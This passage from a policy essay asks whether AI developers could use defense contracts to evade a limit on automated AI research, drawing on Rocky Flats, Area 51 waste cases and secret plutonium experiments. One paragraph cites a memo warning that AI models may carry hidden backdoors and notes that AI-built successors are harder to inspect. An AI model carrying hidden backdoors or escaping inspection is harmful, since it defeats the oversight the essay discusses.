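The Trump administration has pressed developers to supply more, but it has also restrained them. In June 2026, two Anthropic models went offline because of a federal export-control letter. Export controls govern transfers of goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They don't forbid a company from developing a model or using it for its own research.

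Export controls can interfere with a developer's research even when nothing leaves the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States generally counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has similar protection. Controls on a model's weights or the methods behind it could therefore keep some of a developer's foreign researchers off the next project.

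Supplying a model to the Pentagon within the United States is not an export, and export rules contain exceptions for shipments to US agencies abroad. A developer could therefore lose its public customers for a model and still provide it to the military. This difference comes from ordinary export law and does not allow a contract holder to break a separate limit on research.

Executive Order 14409, signed the same month, set up a voluntary program that gives agencies up to 30 days of early access to new models. The program concerns models that a developer is about to release, so it does not clearly cover a model that stays inside the company for research. The order gives government customers an advantage over civilian ones. If the developer in the invented case planned to release its model on April 1, agencies could have it on March 2, the day the Pentagon agreement begins. That would remove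 much of the delay in getting a new model to the military, although access for security testing does not include permission to train a successor.

The administration has not published its framework for releasing new models, so competitors and state regulators cannot check whether it contains separate terms for military customers. A release framework would most naturally apply when a developer prepares to offer a model to customers, not during earlier research.

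### What officials want from automated AI research

There is little direct evidence that officials want to buy automated AI research. The Pentagon's January strategy named seven "pace-setting projects," including AI agents for battle management, combat simulations, a faster way to turn technical intelligence into weapons, and agents for office work. None of the seven is a project to have AI build better AI, although the strategy was otherwise openly ambitious.

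In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study developments that could lead to artificial general intelligence, compare adversaries' progress, and draft policy on adopting and governing such systems. Automated research clearly belongs in that study. However, Congress did not tell the Pentagon to train a frontier model.

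Some of the Pentagon's arguments against Anthropic would also count against buying this research. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned of hidden biases and backdoors. A successor model built largely by AI agents would be harder to inspect than one built by people. An official who took the memo seriously could refuse to buy such a model or insist that the work happen on government computers under government supervision, where civilian inspectors could not see it.

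Departments within the administration sometimes disagree. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Anthropic in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Other agencies had been working with the company on its Mythos model since April. If one department refuses a developer, another might become its customer, and a commerce secretary enforcing a limit on research might have to overrule a defense secretary who wanted the work to continue.

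On the present evidence, the government is more likely to allow this use of defense contracts than to plan it. The Pentagon resists suppliers' restrictions and wants new models quickly, and the D.C. Circuit has given it wide discretion over whom it buys from. But the Pentagon has not needed to pay for successor models, because private investors already finance them. A waiting period would give it a reason to pay, since each new generation would take longer to arrive and a developer could offer to shorten the wait in return for a contract. An official could accept in order to get new agents sooner, without wanting automated AI research for its own sake.

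## What happened when earlier regulated work was done for the military

An official who bought restricted research to get new AI agents sooner would be putting delivery ahead of a civilian rule. In the 1980s, managers at US nuclear weapons plants similarly put delivery ahead of hazardous-waste law, and it took regulators more than a decade to get the power to fine them for it. The outcomes were different for waste disposal at a secret air base and for medical experiments for the nuclear program. In virus research, federal money has brought stricter rules.

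### The claim that waste law did not apply

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976 requires permits for treating, storing and disposing of hazardous waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it, often through the states. Congress applied it to federal as well as private facilities, but let the president exempt a facility when the country's "paramount interest" required it.

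The Energy Department owned the weapons plants and paid private companies to run them. Union Carbide ran the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1983 the department admitted that Y-12 had lost about two million pounds of mercury over the previous decades. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) sued that September.

The department relied on a section of RCRA under which the law does not apply to activities subject to the Atomic Energy Act, except where applying it is "not inconsistent" with that act's requirements. The department compared the two laws in their entirety. The Atomic Energy Act gave states no part in issuing permits, let the department set its own waste standards and restricted access to weapons information. RCRA involved the states, put the EPA in charge of standards and required openness. The department concluded from these differences that its plants were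 exempt from all of RCRA.

The EPA wanted to compare individual requirements instead. On its reading, a plant that had to keep a weapons design from a state inspector would still have to store solvents safely. The two agencies took their disagreement to the Justice Department, which sided with the EPA in February 1984. The Department of Justice's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) would excuse a plant from any individual rule that required it to reveal restricted data, prevented work the Atomic Energy Act authorized, or clashed with an operational need unique to making nuclear material. States also could not use permits to veto a plant's operation.

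Two months later a federal court in Tennessee reached much the same result in LEAF's case. The judge held that RCRA covered Y-12 and that the department had broken a separate water pollution law by discharging pollutants without a permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984).

The Energy Department also wanted its own regulations and orders to count as requirements of the Atomic Energy Act. One such order, from December 1982, told the plants to follow EPA's waste procedures "to the extent practicable." The Department of Justice rejected this position, which would have let the Energy Department create a conflict with RCRA whenever it wanted one. A developer relying on SB 53's clause for conflicting federal contracts would have a better argument, because that clause lets the parties to a contract create the conflict.

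Part of the exemption survived. RCRA does not cover nuclear material itself, and in 1976 the Supreme Court had held that the main water pollution law does not cover radioactive material regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. The agencies kept arguing about "mixed" waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. As Rachel's Hazardous Waste News explained, a 1987 federal rule gave the EPA and the states control of the chemical part and left the radioactive part to the nuclear authorities.

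### Rocky Flats

Rockwell International ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium triggers for nuclear warheads. Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which spent two and a half years investigating the plant, traced the Energy Department's changing claims about whether RCRA, the federal hazardous waste law, applied there. In 1983 the department claimed that the whole plant was exempt from EPA's authority under RCRA. In 1984 it claimed an exemption for mixed waste. It conceded in 1986 that RCRA covered some of this waste, then argued in 1987 that the law did not cover mixed residues, which the plant kept in storage because they contained plutonium. A judge rejected that argument in 1990. The department never asked the president for an exemption.

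The grand jury also reported that from January 1985 the department refused nearly every request by the EPA or Colorado's health department to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 it applied for a permit to burn waste in a new incinerator but would not let the EPA see it.

The department did little checking of its own. When a new plant manager arrived in November 1985, only two of the department's roughly 55 employees at Rocky Flats worked on environmental and safety matters, both part-time. Rockwell drafted letters to regulators and reporters, and department staff retyped them on government letterhead. The department also left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's performance bonuses, which ran into the millions of dollars. The grand jury concluded that Rockwell could earn the bonuses most easily by meeting production goals and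 ignoring the waste rules.

FBI and EPA agents raided the Rocky Flats plant on June 6, 1989. Evidence in the state health department's own files had prompted the investigation, so the regulator had known enough to act but had not. The Department of Energy suspended nuclear operations and replaced the plant's contractor, Rockwell, with EG&G.

The grand jury's report is an accusation, and the government disputed parts of it. Mike Norton, the US attorney for Colorado, rejected the report because he thought there was too little evidence for charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury’s Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. The jurors had wanted to indict both contractors, along with five managers from Rockwell and three from the Energy Department. They did not know that prosecutors had already spent nine months negotiating a plea bargain, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

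In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors and paid $18.5 million. A House subcommittee complained that the deal protected the company and its workers from further prosecution and saved Rockwell millions in fines, according to *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*. The Justice Department conceded it had not handled the case perfectly but denied any improper political influence, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*.

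The contract did not protect Rockwell from conviction, but the Department of Energy acknowledges in its history of the site that contractors there had protection from most financial risks. When neighbors sued over contamination, the defense argued that Rockwell's employees had acted with department officials' knowledge and approval, according to Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville*. The suit lasted 26 years before the parties proposed a $375 million settlement, which would cover about 15,000 land- and homeowners, according to Courthouse News' *$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant*.

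The Energy Department itself paid no penalty. The grand jury wrote that some department employees ignored the EPA's requests because they knew one federal agency could not punish another. In April 1992, the Supreme Court held in a case about an Ohio uranium plant that states could not fine federal agencies for past RCRA violations either, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity.

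Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, sixteen years after it first applied RCRA to federal facilities. The act made federal agencies liable for fines under RCRA and let the EPA issue orders against them. Because the country had few places to treat mixed waste, Congress gave the Energy Department three years before it could be fined for storing such waste, and required a treatment plan for each site. By 1995, in the Department of Energy's *Environmental Compliance*, the department's Oak Ridge office described its policy as following the "letter and intent" of environmental law. A policy statement is weak evidence of what happened on the site, but this one is very different from the claim of a total exemption.

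### The secret base at Groom Lake

Workers at an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, alleged that the open burning of hazardous waste there had poisoned them. In 1994 former workers and a worker's widow brought two suits under RCRA, one accusing the Air Force of breaking the law and the other accusing the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish its findings. The Air Force operated the base itself, so the case is more useful for understanding secrecy than the position of contractors.

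The suit against the Air Force failed because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets out of court. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed it for ten categories of information, including the base's missions, its contracting relationships and "security sensitive environmental data." The government argued that an enemy could piece together a secret from harmless facts. The workers therefore could not get evidence that the base had any hazardous waste, and all their claims required that evidence. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

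The suit against the EPA got further. EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, after the workers had sued. The agency gave its report to Nevada officials with security clearances and signed an agreement with the Air Force on future compliance. The trial judge then ruled that RCRA required the EPA to publish the results unless the president granted an exemption.

On September 29, 1995, President Clinton exempted the base from any waste-law rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorized people, but it still had to obey the rest of the law. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said the exemption was meant to remove uncertainty created by the lawsuit. The exemption lasted a year at a time, and the White House was still renewing it in 2003.

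Presidents can go much further than this. In 1980 Carter completely exempted Fort Allen, a military site in Puerto Rico that the government wanted to use for refugees, from RCRA and other environmental laws.

Groom Lake shows that a regulator can inspect a very secret site without publishing anything. It gives less assurance that a regulator will do so unprompted, because the Ninth Circuit attributed EPA's inspections to the lawsuit. The workers never learned from the court what they had breathed. People outside the government have to trust that the inspectors were competent and that the Air Force fixed any problems they found.

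The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, so a private developer could not claim it. If California sued a developer over research agents, the Pentagon would have to step in and persuade a judge that the evidence contained military secrets. That would be hard in the version of the invented case where the agents run on the company's machines and nothing is classified, and much easier in the version where they run on a classified network.

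### Secret experiments on people

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. Much of the work took place at universities, including Rochester, Chicago and California.

No general federal law on research consent existed at the time. The rule came from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program in January 1947. In an April letter, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that research on patients have some prospect of helping them, and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In a November letter, he called for the patient's informed consent in writing. All 17 injections carried out before these letters violated both conditions, according to *The AEC's Reaction* by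 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994.

The commission kept the injections secret, although some of its scientists thought releasing the reports would not harm the country. A declassification officer warned that publication could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit." Another 1947 memo ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that might hurt public opinion or lead to suits, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). In 1950, scientists compiled a full account of the injections. This account became a basis for plutonium safety rules, but it was unavailable to the public until 1971.

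The consent rules were also hard for researchers to find. ACHRE found that the commission barely circulated its 1947 requirements among its own researchers. In 1953 the secretary of defense adopted the Nuremberg Code, the standard for human experiments that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors, but the document was stamped top secret, according to a committee report held by the National Security Archive.

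The public first learned several of the patients' names in 1993, from the *Albuquerque Tribune*. ACHRE published its final report in October 1995 after collecting hundreds of thousands of pages of records. In a passage quoted by AIP, the committee judged that the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public had probably done more damage than the radiation.

ACHRE also warned that subjects of classified research still lacked adequate protection because officials could waive informed consent, even though the Common Rule, the main federal policy on human research, applied to this work. Clinton's memorandum, published in the Federal Register (1997), prohibited such waivers and required researchers to tell subjects that the project was classified. Agencies also had to disclose how many secret human studies they ran each year.

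ACHRE had wanted an independent panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances to approve each secret study, but the administration did not accept this. According to the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Building Public Trust*, agencies would instead add a nongovernmental member to the ordinary review board, and any member who objected to a study could appeal to the head of the agency.

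The rules for secret research are now stricter in some respects than those for open research. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), review boards can waive consent for ordinary studies that pose minimal risk if the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and the research would be impracticable without it. The Department of Energy (2016) allows no waivers, expedited reviews or exemptions for classified studies. Aftergood (2016), in *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy*, notes that the board must include a member from outside government with a security clearance. These rules came almost seventy years after Wilson's letters, and a national scandal was a major reason for them.

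### When federal money brings stricter rules

Most rules on human research apply because the government funds it. The Common Rule covers research funded by any of 19 federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*. It mostly doesn't cover privately funded research unless the institution has agreed to apply it to all its research, though drug trials have their own regulations. The Department of Defense (2011) separately barred spending its money on experiments on people without their prior informed consent, with limited exceptions. A company that accepts Pentagon money for an experiment on people can therefore take on duties that a privately funded competitor doesn't have.

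In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had federal or private funding for such work to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception if the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

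The same approach would reverse the loophole in AI research. If the Pentagon made a 90-day wait a condition of its awards, the hypothetical developer would have to wait because it had signed the agreement, while a competitor with no defense contracts could start immediately.

The 2014 pause on federal funding for some gain-of-function research stopped a good deal of academic virologists' work because they depend heavily on federal grants. A similar condition on Pentagon funding probably wouldn't restrain frontier AI developers much, since they could turn down an award and do the research anyway. The Pentagon would also have to want the condition, and the 2014 pause had an exception for national security.

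### How far the comparison holds

In the nuclear and air base cases, the government created the work. Rocky Flats opened in 1952 to make weapons parts that no civilian customer could buy. RCRA came 24 years later, so the Energy Department was defending an existing arrangement against a new law. Frontier AI research, by contrast, began in private companies with large civilian markets, and a developer using the loophole would move its ordinary research under a defense contract after a limit took effect. None of these cases involves such a move, so they offer almost no evidence of how often companies would attempt it.

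Rockwell also had much less to gain than an AI developer does. It could earn bigger bonuses and avoid the cost of handling waste properly, but it had no commercial version of the triggers to improve with what it learned. The return flow of knowledge from military work to commercial products gives an AI developer a motive that the weapons contractors lacked.

However, an AI developer would not have the Energy Department's strongest protection. Regulators struggled at the weapons plants largely because a federal agency owned them and was immune from fines. A developer's data centers are private property, and even Rockwell, which worked on government property, was convicted of crimes. The situation would be much more like Rocky Flats if government employees ran the research agents on a classified network.

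But private ownership does not rule out a national security exemption. Nearly every major environmental law has one, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America Needs a NEPA Defense Exemption* (2025), which proposes that Congress add another. In April 2025 President Trump used such a clause in the Clean Air Act to give dozens of coal-fired power plants two more years to meet limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants. These commercial plants sold electricity to the public and needed no defense contract. For an AI developer, an exemption from a friendly president could be a simpler way around a limit than a prototype agreement, though a public proclamation is much easier to see and challenge.

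AI research is also harder to detect than hazardous waste, which people can notice when mercury gets into creeks or workers see smoke. A training run uses a lot of electricity, but so does running a finished model for customers, and most of the evidence that would distinguish the two is in logs that the developer or the Pentagon controls. The medical experiments are therefore a better guide than the hazardous waste cases to how long restricted research could stay hidden. The plutonium injections left little evidence outside the patients' bodies and the government's files, and they stayed secret for far longer than the problems at Rocky Flats.

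Slow enforcement also matters more for AI. The raid on Rocky Flats came more than eight years after RCRA took effect in November 1980. The Groom Lake suits took over three years to get through the courts, which is about a dozen 90-day waits. When the law is enforced that late, waste is still in the ground and someone can be made to clean it up, but a head start in research is already over. A court could fine the developer and set a precedent for the next contract, but it could not give competitors back the three months they lost.

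At Rocky Flats, the Energy Department wanted triggers, paid Rockwell to produce them and was supposed to make sure the company obeyed the law. That conflict of interest does not depend on who started the work. A Pentagon office that pays on delivery for research agents would have the same reason to overlook a waiting period, and even less expertise in enforcing one. The early secrecy about the plutonium injections shows the risk of letting a sponsor classify information that embarrasses it, whether the researchers work for a university or an AI company.

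The EPA's inspection of Groom Lake is probably the most useful precedent for a law on AI research. Inspectors with clearances could read training logs on a classified network and check whether a developer had used its newest model too early, without telling the public anything about the project. But the federal government decides who gets a clearance, so state inspectors would need its cooperation to examine its own project.
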